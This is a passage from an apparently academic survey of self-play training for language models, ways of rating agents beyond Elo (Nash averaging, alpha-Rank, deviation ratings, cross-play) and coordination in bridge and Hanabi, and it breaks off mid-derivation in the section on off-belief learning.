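In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (a three-card game much like the small poker game between Ann and Bob) and Simple Negotiation, in which the players trade resources. All three games had zero-sum rewards. People normally trade because both sides can gain, but under these rewards no trade could raise both players' scores.

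One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and the reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Because the player who moves first often has an advantage, Liu and colleagues kept a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the results in each game $G$ for each role $p$. They trained the model on the difference between the actual result and this average:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)R_p, \qquad \text{advantage} = R_p - b_{G,p},$$

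where $R_p$ is the result and $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average changes. If the first player at tic-tac-toe scores 0.4 on average, a win in that role counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out any reasoning, and their results on other tests fell.

Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. They compared self-play with training a model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores in per cent.

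| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Playing three simple games improved mathematics in all five models, but the gains were large only in the first three, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The other two had already had more of this kind of training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from bringing out abilities that other training would also bring out.

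Opponents that did not learn were less useful. Training against random play failed, and training against a fixed language model helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. One model's win rate against its fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, while the self-play model continued to win about half its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues took the steady win rate as a sign that the challenge kept growing, but this is weak evidence because two players cycling through moves in rock-paper-scissors without improving would also each win half the time. Self-play also led to higher benchmark scores than the fixed opponents did, which is better evidence.

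These games also cannot supply harder problems for long. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw, and Kuhn Poker is small enough to solve by hand. Training on Kuhn Poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point. SPIRAL supports the claim that models learn more from an opponent that adapts than from a fixed one, but it does not test whether competition can keep generating harder tasks.

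*Stratagem* (2026) makes a different criticism of this kind of training, that rewarding a model only for the final result can teach it tricks that work in only one game. It proposes adjusting how much the model learns from each game it plays, and reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming.

### More games or better opponents?

The "problem problem" soon returned, because researchers had to write the games by hand. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write new zero-sum games within fixed templates. A second model from a different family then programmed each game from the same written rules, and the game was rejected if the two programs ever gave different results. This added 26 games to SPIRAL's three, and varying the rules and board sizes produced many more versions.

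Li and colleagues first trained a model to imitate Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself, then improved it through its own self-play. The next table shows average scores on 13 benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 45.5 before this training. The training runs in the first three rows used the same amount of text.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
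| Imitation on reasoning problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| Imitation on the generated games | 62.5 |
| Imitation on the generated games, then self-play | 64.9 |

Imitating a larger model produced 17 points of the 19.4-point gain, and self-play produced the other 2.4. The other three models gained between 0.3 and 2.8 points from self-play. Self-play might have added more on its own, since it came second and had less left to improve. But most of the gain evidently didn't require an opponent that improves along with the learner.

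Ordinary reasoning problems did almost as well as the generated games for Qwen3-4B-Base, and did better by 5.8 points for Mistral-Nemo, one of the other models. The games do have the practical advantage that their rules determine who won, so nobody has to write out correct answers.

Adding families of games helped more than adding recorded games. With the number of recorded games held fixed, going from 4 families to 23 raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5. With all 29 families, using more than about 1,000 recorded games brought no further gain. New tasks in this experiment came mainly from the program that wrote the games, as in POET, and much less from the players.

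### Competitive and cooperative games compared

If conflict were what made self-play useful, cooperative games should be worse for training. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested this with a single negotiation game. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls, which they value differently, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If the first player's share is worth $X$ to that player and the second player's share is worth $Y$ to the second, the first player's reward is

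$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y,$$

and the second player's is $Y + \lambda X$. Suppose the shares are worth 7 and 6. With $\lambda = 1$, both players get 13 and the game is fully cooperative. With $\lambda = 0$, they get 7 and 6, and their motives are mixed. With $\lambda = -1$, they get 1 and −1, and the game is zero-sum.

Liao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself, trained it on the conversations with above-average scores, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They also tested the cooperative and mixed-motive versions with paid human players.

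| Game | Score with a copy, before and after | Score with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Mixed-motive | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |

In the zero-sum version, the models got better at reaching agreements with themselves but did not improve against GPT-4. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the autocurriculum argument, but the comparison is not quite a fair test of competition. A player in this version can guarantee 0 by refusing every deal, and an opponent who understands the game will never accept a losing one, so good players have almost nothing to negotiate. Liao and colleagues also had to change how they selected conversations for this version, because too few games ended with a positive score.

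In the other two versions, GPT-3.5 improved mostly by learning to follow the rules and stop inventing items, so those gains were not signs of increasingly clever bargaining either. Before training, it reached a valid agreement with its copy in only 6.8 per cent of games. Afterwards it did so in more than 90 per cent, which accounts for nearly all the improvement. The result still shows that self-play can teach a language model something useful for working with people, without any conflict between the players.

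*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared games by training copies of Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker or a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, and another copy on all three. It then tested the models on mathematics and science questions in three settings: alone, debating each other, and working together in a system called AutoGen. The table gives average scores in per cent.

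| Self-play training | Alone | Debate | Working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn Poker | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Small Hanabi | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

Yuan and colleagues concluded that competitive training helps most in debate and cooperative training helps most when models work together. Only the first claim fits the averages. Models trained on either competitive game did better in debate than the model trained on Hanabi, a cooperative game, but the poker-trained model did exactly as well as the Hanabi-trained model at working together. The differences are also small. The largest gain that Yuan and colleagues highlight, 10 percentage points on a mathematics competition, amounts to three more correct answers out of 30.

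The model trained on all three games did best in both group settings, but this could be because its practice was more varied or because it mixed conflict and cooperation. Separating the two explanations would require training one model on three competitive games and another on three cooperative games, with the same amount of practice for each.

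## Elo ratings, exploitability and what replaces them outside zero-sum games

A contest is easy to score because its rules determine who won, so nobody has to judge the quality of play. The test also has no fixed ceiling, since a stronger opponent always makes it harder. Evaluators learn less from the result of a cooperative game. If two drivers both keep left, they get the best possible payoff, but this doesn't show which of them drives better or how either would manage with a partner who keeps right.

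### Elo ratings

Chess organisers, Go servers and many AI researchers use the rating system of Arpad Elo. It gives each player $i$ a single number, $r_i$, and predicts that $i$ will beat $j$ with probability

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

A player rated 1,700 should therefore beat a player rated 1,500 with probability $1/(1+10^{-0.5})$, or about 76 per cent. After each match, the ratings move towards the result:

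$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + \eta\,(S_{ij}-\hat p_{ij}),$$

where $S_{ij}$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $\eta$ is usually 16 or 32. At 32, the favourite in this match gains about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 by losing. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the players are dividing a fixed total of rating points. The formula has no entry for a match in which both did well.

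Rating players with a single number also assumes that skill can be measured on one scale. If Ann is rated 200 points above Bob and Bob 200 above Carol, the Elo formula gives Ann a 91 per cent chance of beating Carol. The assumption fails for rock, paper and scissors, which all end up with the same rating, so the formula gives every match even odds although paper always beats rock.

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) found the same failure among real Go programs. They looked at Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one with a network that estimates who is winning and the other with a network that suggests moves.

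| Match | Elo's prediction for the first program | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (estimates) against AlphaGo (suggestions) | 41% | 70% |
| AlphaGo (suggestions) against Zen | 67% | 100% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (estimates) | 42% | 60% |

The three programs beat one another in a circle, and Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues improved the predictions to 72, 98 and 55 per cent by giving each program two extra numbers to represent the circular part of its results. However, with several numbers for each program, the ratings no longer show which one is best.

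Adding a copy of an agent can also shift the ratings, even though no agent has become better or worse. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99 per cent of the time, all three have the same rating. If a second copy of C is then added and every pair plays equally often, B usually beats both copies and A usually loses to both. Elo ratings settle where each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which here puts B about 90 points above the average and A about 90 below. The formula then gives B a 74 per cent chance of beating A, although B actually loses 99 per cent of their matches. Balduzzi and colleagues warned that this can also distort training, because some methods use ratings to decide which agents to keep.

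### Nash averaging and α-Rank

Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy, Nash averaging, weights opponents by how much they matter. Imagine two managers who each choose an agent to send into a match, at random if they like. If agent $i$ beats agent $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$, the first manager's payoff is the log-odds

$$A_{ij} = \log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}},$$

and the second manager's is the negative of that. The managers' game has a Nash equilibrium, and each agent's rating is its average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture.

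For A, B and C, the equilibrium is to send each a third of the time, and all three have a rating of 0. After the second C joins, the mixture becomes a third A, a third B and a sixth for each copy of C. A win rate of 99 per cent corresponds to log-odds of about 4.6, so A's rating is

$$\tfrac13(4.6) - \tfrac16(4.6) - \tfrac16(4.6) = 0.$$

The copies share the weight that C had alone, and no rating changes.

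Nash averaging relies on the managers' game being zero-sum. A linear program can then find an equilibrium, and exactly one equilibrium spreads the weight most evenly, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose between equilibria. With general payoffs, different equilibria can produce different ratings, and finding even one can be intractable. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) gives these two problems as reasons for limiting Nash averaging to two-player zero-sum games.

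It has drawbacks there too, since a very small change in the results can make a rating jump, in one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples from 0 to about −1.5. They also applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, treating the choice of game as an opponent that picks the hardest tests. Human players then tied with the best programs, which suggests that the usual averages had favoured games that suit programs. A test suite is not really an opponent, however, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that such a rating may depend on only a few tasks, and that ignoring copies of a task leaves no way to give important tasks more weight.

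Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, replaced the equilibrium with a model of evolution.

1. Play the agents against one another and enter their average payoffs in a table.
2. Imagine one population for each role in the game, in which every member uses the same agent. Occasionally one member tries a different agent, which either takes over that population or dies out. A higher payoff makes a takeover more likely.
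3. Calculate how much of the time the populations spend in each combination of agents in the long run.
4. Rank the agents by those shares of time.

The number α sets how strongly payoffs influence the takeovers, and the evaluator raises it until the ranking stops changing. In rock-paper-scissors, each move gets a third of the time. In a game like the friends' choice of restaurant, both populations choose one restaurant half the time and the other restaurant the rest of the time.

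These shares exist and are unique for any payoffs and any number of players, so α-Rank does not require a zero-sum game. The computation grows polynomially with the number of combinations, but that number is itself a limit, since six roles with four agents each already give 4,096. Apart from small textbook games, Omidshafiei and colleagues demonstrated the method only on competitive games (Go, chess, simulated soccer and poker).

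α-Rank also gives an unhelpful answer in the prisoner's dilemma. Confessing takes over both populations, much as it did in Tuyls and Parsons's model, so mutual confession comes first. The method ranks agents by what survives, which need not be good for the players.

### NashConv

Exploitability, which measures how far one player's strategy falls short of its guarantee, has a more direct extension. NashConv adds up how much each player could gain by changing strategy alone:

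$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\sigma) = \sum_i \Big[\max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ lists everybody's strategies and $\sigma_{-i}$ lists those of everybody except player $i$. The score is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. If Ann bluffs with half her jacks and Bob calls half her bets in the small poker game, her exploitability is $\tfrac1{12}$ and his is $\tfrac16$, so NashConv is $\tfrac14$. When NashConv is zero, each player's strategy guarantees them at least the value of the game against any opponent.

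In the prisoner's dilemma, a lower score means a worse result.

| What the suspects do | NashConv | Total years in jail |
|---|---|---|
| Both deny | 2 | 2 |
| One denies, one confesses | 1 | 4 |
| Both confess | 0 | 6 |

If both prisoners deny, each could save a year by confessing, so NashConv is 2. It is 0 if both confess, because neither can gain by changing alone. Training two programs to minimise NashConv would therefore push them towards both confessing, the outcome with the longest total sentence.

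The drivers show a different weakness, which is that a pair's NashConv in their game applies only to that pair. Suppose one training run produces a pair of drivers who keep left and another produces a pair who keep right. Both pairs have a NashConv of zero and the best possible payoff. If a driver from the first pair meets one from the second, they collide, each gets 0, and NashConv is 2. In a two-player zero-sum game, the score would have stayed at zero because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable.

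### Cross-play and Melting Pot

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs to test whether they can coordinate with partners they did not train with. For example, if two runs learn to keep left and one learns to keep right, agents from the first two runs can pass each other, but either would collide with an agent from the third.

| | Partner from run 1 (left) | Partner from run 2 (right) | Partner from run 3 (left) |
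|---|---|---|---|
| Agent from run 1 (left) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent from run 2 (right) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent from run 3 (left) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal entries are the agents' payoffs with the partners they trained with, and here they average 1. The other entries average $\tfrac13$, so two-thirds of the payoff depended on playing with a training partner. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* introduced this kind of comparison, called joint-policy correlation, to detect agents that had adapted too closely to their training partners. In its experiments, the problem worsened as agents saw less of their surroundings. Researchers later used cross-play scores to expose the same weakness in agents playing the card game Hanabi.

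The evaluator has to decide how different the new partners should be. Agents from two runs of the same algorithm may share habits that a person or another laboratory's program does not. A high score with partners trained by the same algorithm is therefore weak evidence that an agent will play well with unfamiliar ones.

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) widened the range of partners used to test agents in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Melting Pot's more than 80 test scenarios cover social dilemmas, reciprocity, sharing resources and dividing up tasks, and each places agents in a situation they did not train for. Writing so many tests by hand would take a great deal of work. Because one agent's behaviour is part of another's environment, the researchers reduced this work by training other agents to populate the scenarios. The tests revealed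 weaknesses in standard algorithms that were not apparent from their training scores.

Such a test can rank agents only relative to the partners it uses. Suppose two agents each play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with every test partner. One always confesses. The other reciprocates, denying in the first round and then copying its partner's last move. Some test partners also reciprocate, and the rest always deny.

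| Agent | Years in jail with a partner who always denies | Years in jail with a partner who reciprocates |
|---|---|---|
| Always confesses | 0 | 27 |
| Reciprocates | 10 | 10 |

The agent that always confesses has the better average if fewer than about 37 per cent of the partners reciprocate, and the reciprocator does if the share is higher. Neither agent behaves differently in the two cases, so the designer of the test in effect chooses the winner by choosing the partners. The result of a contest also depends on the opponents, but a minimax strategy guarantees a program a minimum expected score against any of them.

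Researchers can also use Melting Pot without its harder tests. *CoDreamer* (2024) used four of the games but left out the scenarios with unfamiliar agents, so its agents never had to adapt to strangers. It also rewarded every agent with the sum of all the agents' rewards, which removed any conflict of interest between them. These choices are reasonable for studying cooperative performance, which was the paper's stated aim.

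### Joint welfare

Adding up the players' payoffs is useful in the prisoner's dilemma, where the total is best when both prisoners deny the crime. The measure is useless in a zero-sum game because every outcome has the same total, so researchers studying such games had no reason to develop it.

The total is only one way of combining payoffs. If one outcome gives two players 10 and 0 and another gives them 4 and 4, the first has the higher total but the second gives the worse-off player more. An evaluator has to decide how much inequality to accept and whether the players' payoffs share a unit, which is not necessary when comparing winning percentages. If the second player's 4 is in pounds, writing it in pence would raise the second outcome's total from 8 to 404.

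The welfare players can reach also depends on what they are allowed to share. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a version of chicken, a game in which each player either yields or dares, where a shared random signal raises the players' total welfare from 9.33 to 10.5 without messages during play or changes to the game's rewards. A comparison between two training methods would therefore be misleading if only one supplied such a signal.

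### Votes and equilibria

Voting methods treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, then combine the rankings with a voting rule. Nobody has to decide how many points in one game equal a point in another. However, a narrow win counts as much as a large one. An agent that does slightly better than another on two tasks and far worse on a third still wins two votes to one.

Voting across tasks can also produce cycles. If three tasks rank the agents A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) discusses voting rules that put an agent first if it beats every other agent head to head. When no such agent exists, these rules can give different results, so the evaluator must choose both a rule and the tasks that count as votes.

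Another approach still uses equilibria but lets the players coordinate. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) rates each strategy by its expected payoff when the players follow a correlated equilibrium or a looser version of one. These are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, but a game may have many, so the method also needs a rule for choosing one, such as picking the equilibrium with the most evenly spread probabilities or the one with the highest total payoff.

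Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, chose the equilibrium that is hardest to leave. A strategy's rating is what a player would gain on average by abandoning the shared plan and always using that strategy instead:

$$r_i(a_i') = \sum_{a}\sigma^*(a)\,\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big].$$

Here $\sigma^*$ is the plan, a probability for each combination of actions $a$. No rating can be above zero, because nobody gains by leaving an equilibrium. For the drivers, the best plan of this kind is a shared coin toss that sends both left or both right. A driver who ignores the toss and always keeps left gets $\tfrac12$ instead of 1, so left is rated $-\tfrac12$, and so is right.

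Each game has exactly one set of deviation ratings, which can be computed with linear programs. Adding copies of a strategy to the game does not change the ratings. Earlier ratings with this property worked only for two-player zero-sum games, and according to Marris and colleagues, deviation ratings are the first to have it in games with any number of players and any payoffs.

Rating left and right equally is fair, but it doesn't help a driver predict which side a new partner will choose. The ratings don't help the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma either. The only plan both would follow is to confess, so confessing is rated 0 and denying −1. Marris and colleagues prove that their ratings have a property they consider desirable, which is that a strategy never rates lower than one it always matches or beats. Any rating with this property must rate confessing at least as high as denying.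 Ranking denying higher requires scoring the joint result instead of each player's own.

Marris and colleagues also ran a simulation that used ratings to select which strategies survived. In a general-sum game, selecting by deviation ratings brought the surviving strategies closer to equilibrium, while selecting by simple averages did not. Average payoffs fell under both methods, so moving closer to equilibrium did not leave the players better off.

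### Language models

The most influential rankings of language models are also based on contests. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people choose the better of two models' answers to the same prompt, and the site computes Elo ratings from their choices. Marris and colleagues argue that this is naturally a three-player general-sum game between two models and a prompt, and that Elo's limitations have reduced it to a two-player zero-sum game. This reduction hides models that excel at one kind of prompt, and it lets people raise a model's rating by submitting many similar prompts that suit it.

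The three-player version was tested on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, using data from August 2024. The player that chose the tasks earned more when a task separated the two models. Simple averages and Elo gave almost the same ranking, while under deviation ratings GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first. Each was strongest on a different task. The tie may be more accurate than an order that depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains, though it may not help someone who has to buy one model.

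Contests are now also used to test language models directly. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena in 2025 with chess. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes the opening event of 4 to 7 August, a knockout between eight general-purpose language models. A knockout is entertaining to watch but measures strength poorly, so the permanent ranking uses a different format. Every pair of models plays more than a hundred matches, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*.

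*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced two more games that February, poker and Werewolf. The poker variant is heads-up no-limit hold'em, which Libratus played in 2017. In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a hostile group, and the others try to identify them through discussion and votes. Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the platform's rankings at the time, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*.

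Unlike chess, Werewolf tests how well players communicate and detect lies. The villagers also have to work together without knowing who is on their side. But one group still wins and the other loses, so the two groups can't both gain by cooperating with each other.

The Concordia contest tested how well agents built on language models generalise to new situations in which interests partly agree and partly conflict (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). The team included several of Melting Pot's creators, and the article credits dozens of contestants, so mixed-motive evaluation has an active following. However, its organisers have to make decisions about partners and payoffs that the organisers of a chess tournament don't face.

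### Does easy scoring still steer the choice of game?

If Marris and colleagues are right, Chatbot Arena is the clearest case, because its rating method determined which game the evaluators thought they were scoring. The evidence from Game Arena is weaker. All three of its games produce winners and losers, and Google promoted the addition of poker and Werewolf as "new objective measures". But chess and poker also have large audiences and long histories as AI tests, and Kelly's stated reason for adding poker and Werewolf was that real decisions rarely involve complete information.

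Ease of scoring also cannot explain a preference for contests over common-interest games, since a team that shares one payoff already has a single score. It explains much better why evaluators would avoid mixed-motive games, where they must first decide whose payoff counts and which partners are fair. The advantage of a contest over a cooperative game is that it can stay useful as models improve. Two models that both get better at chess can keep playing each other, whereas a cooperative task can no longer separate models once they all get full marks.

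## Bridge and Hanabi: card games that need a partner

The rules of bridge and Hanabi forbid partners from freely sharing what they see, whereas OpenAI could give its five Dota 2 heroes the same view of the map. A player in either card game knows things that a partner needs, and can pass them on only through bids, hints and the choice of cards. Bridge is still a contest between two sides, while Hanabi has no opponents.

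### Bridge

Bridge is a zero-sum game between two partnerships of two players. Each player gets 13 cards. The game begins with an auction, in which a bid is an offer to win a certain number of the 13 tricks with a certain suit, or no suit, as trumps. The highest bid becomes the contract. One member of the side that won the auction, the declarer, then plays both of that side's hands, with the partner's cards face up on the table. The other two players defend.

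Partners need to know about each other's cards to choose a good contract, and they can exchange this information only by bidding. Many bids therefore have an agreed meaning that differs from the literal one. In the widely used Stayman convention, when one player opens with one no-trump, the partner bids two clubs to ask whether the opener holds four hearts or four spades. Literally, the bid is an offer to win eight tricks with clubs as trumps. An opener who doesn't know the convention may pass, leaving the pair in a contract that neither wanted. The opponents hear every bid and may ask what it means, so the code isn't secret.

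Matthew Ginsberg's program GIB, which won the world computer championship in 1998, handled hidden cards by sampling. It dealt the unseen cards at random many times, consistent with the bidding and play so far, scored each possible play in every deal as if all the cards were visible, and chose the card with the best average score. This method is weak when the declarer has to guess which opponent holds a queen. Because the queen is visible in every sampled deal, the scores are calculated as if the declarer will always guess correctly later, and a play that would first reveal where the queen is gets no credit for doing so. For bidding, GIB relied heavily on rules written by people.

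Later researchers had programs learn the bidding code. Yeh and Lin (2016), in *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on raw card data without any human bidding rules, and reported that it did better than a champion program using a human-designed system. In 2018, Tian and colleagues also rewarded their program for informative bids. *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2021) explains that Tian's program learned to predict a player's hidden cards from each bid, and was rewarded more for bids that left the partner less uncertain. It needed to see the hidden cards during training.

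In a real auction, the opponents bid too. *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (2019) described a system for this case that learned first from expert games and then from self-play. One network estimated the partner's cards, and another used that estimate to choose the bid. The experiments suggested that the opponents' cards matter much less than the partner's for finding the best contract.

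In March 2022 NooK, a program by the French company NukkAI, outscored eight world champions in Paris. The match left out the bidding, and both NooK and the champions played only as declarer. A declarer controls both of the partnership's hands, so no player had to understand a partner. The match left open whether a program could bid, declare and defend as well as a leading human pair. A program that invents its own bidding code also has an easier task when its partner is a copy of itself than when its partner is a person with a different system.

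### What a hint means in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build a pile in each colour from 1 to 5 and scores a point per card, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint identifies every card of one colour or rank in another player's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and the team recovers a token by discarding a card or completing a pile. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and it scores zero if it loses all three.

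In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to identify the colour and rank of all 25 cards the team wants to play, so players have to infer more from a hint than its literal content.

Suppose Bob opens a two-player game of Hanabi by telling Ann that her newest card is green, and Ann can see no green cards in Bob's hand. Only a 1 can be played at this point, and three of the ten green cards are 1s, so the hint alone gives Ann a 30 per cent chance of playing the card successfully. If they have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the chance is 100 per cent. But Bob may follow a different convention, in which naming a colour means "keep this card", and Ann may be holding the only green 5. If she plays it, the team loses a life and can score no more than 24.

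Experienced players also use hints that seem to be mistakes, such as the finesse. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol take turns in that order, a 2 can be played only on the white pile, and the red pile is empty. Ann tells Carol that one of her cards is a 2. Carol will assume it is the white 2, but Bob can see that it is red. He concludes that Ann would risk this only if he held the red 1, so he plays his newest card. Carol can then play her red 2, so one hint token has produced two successful plays.

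### The Hanabi Challenge

Bard and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind or Google Brain, proposed Hanabi as a successor to chess, Go and poker. They argued that it emphasizes the ability to reason about what others believe and intend, which psychologists call theory of mind. They also pointed out that equilibria in Hanabi, unlike those in two-player zero-sum games, are not interchangeable.

"The Hanabi Challenge: A New Frontier for AI Research" sets two tests. The first measures an agent's average score in self-play. The second, ad hoc team play, puts an agent with teammates it has never played with, after it has seen ten games they played among themselves. The next table gives average self-play scores from 2019.

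| Program | Source of its strategy | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | Hand-written rules | 22.99 | 20.25 |
| WTFWThat | Hand-written code | 19.45 | 24.89 |
| Rainbow | Learning, 100 million turns | 20.64 | 15.26 |
| ACHA | Learning, 20 billion turns | 22.73 | 16.80 |
| BAD | Learning, with explicit tracking of beliefs | 23.92 | not tested |

The Hanabi program WTFWThat came close to a perfect score with five players using a trick from mathematical puzzles. In a simple version, the hint-giver assigns a number to each teammate's hand, adds the numbers, and chooses a hint that stands for the remainder after division by a fixed number. Each teammate can see the others' hands, so they can subtract those numbers to find their own. One hint therefore gives all four teammates information about their hands, if they all know the code.

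For the second test, Bard and colleagues paired ten separately trained ACHA agents and one Rainbow agent with one another in two-player games. Each agent scored 20 or more with a copy of itself. With the others, scores fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero. One ACHA agent used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card could be discarded, while another used them to show which card to play. The agents could not learn from the ten sample games, so the experiment measured only whether their conventions happened to match. The scoring rule also made the drop look larger, because a team that lost its last life scored zero even if it had already played ten cards correctly.

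### Other-Play

A game with ten levers shows why self-play leads to this failure. Two strangers each choose a lever and get a payoff only if they choose the same one. Nine identical levers pay 1, and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 with its training partner. A separately trained partner has probably settled on another, so the expected payoff between strangers is $\tfrac19$, or about 0.11. Strangers do best by choosing the tenth lever, which self-play would not settle on because it pays less than the others.

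Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, turned this reasoning into a training method. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected score $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$. Other-Play instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\,J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\,\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours.

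1. Before each training game, the program draws a separate rearrangement of the colours for each player.
2. The players see and act on the relabelled game, so one player's green may be the other's blue.
3. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raises their joint score.

A rule such as "green means discard your first card" fails in training because the partner may receive the hint as "blue". Conventions based on ranks still work because the rank labels do not change.

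Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, then the strongest learning method for Hanabi. They also tested an auxiliary task in which agents predicted whether each of their own cards was playable or safe to discard. They trained 12 agents with each method and paired every agent with the other 11 to get the cross-play score.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
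| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods score about 24 in self-play, so those scores alone give no reason to prefer one. The auxiliary task, which has nothing to do with relabelling, helped more than Other-Play alone. Other-Play also misses conventions that don't depend on a particular colour. One agent learned to use any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works equally well however the colours are rearranged. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) tries to close such gaps by learning a wider set of relabellings than the game's rules provide.

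Cross-play usually means pairing agents that differ only in the random numbers used in training, though independent engineers would also write different programs. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters for Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative card game. They trained 22 versions of the program with different technical settings and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This suggests that small differences in programming matter little for Other-Play in Yokai. However, all the partners used Other-Play, so the test doesn't show how well the agents would play with strangers that use another method.

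### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) tried to prevent private conventions by targeting their source, the inferences agents draw from a partner's past moves. It illustrates the idea with a small game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light without losing any points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. She can also end the game, which earns the pair 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns them half a point.

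Agents trained by self-play signal with the light. Turning it on means "dog" in about half of the training runs and "cat" in the rest, so agents from separate runs score 10 or −10 when paired, and average about zero. Agents trained by off-belief learning remove the barrier instead and always earn 5.

1. Start with a policy $\pi_0$ that moves at random.
2. Train a network to estimate a player's own hidden cards on the assumption that every past move came from $\pi_0$. A random player's choice of hint reveals nothing about its intentions, so a hint that a card is green means only that the card is green.
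3. Draw a possible hand from these estimates, and simulate what follows if everybody plays the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on.
4. Adjust $\pi_1$ towards the moves that lead to the best results.

If $h$ is everything a player has seen and done so far, the value that guides the learning is

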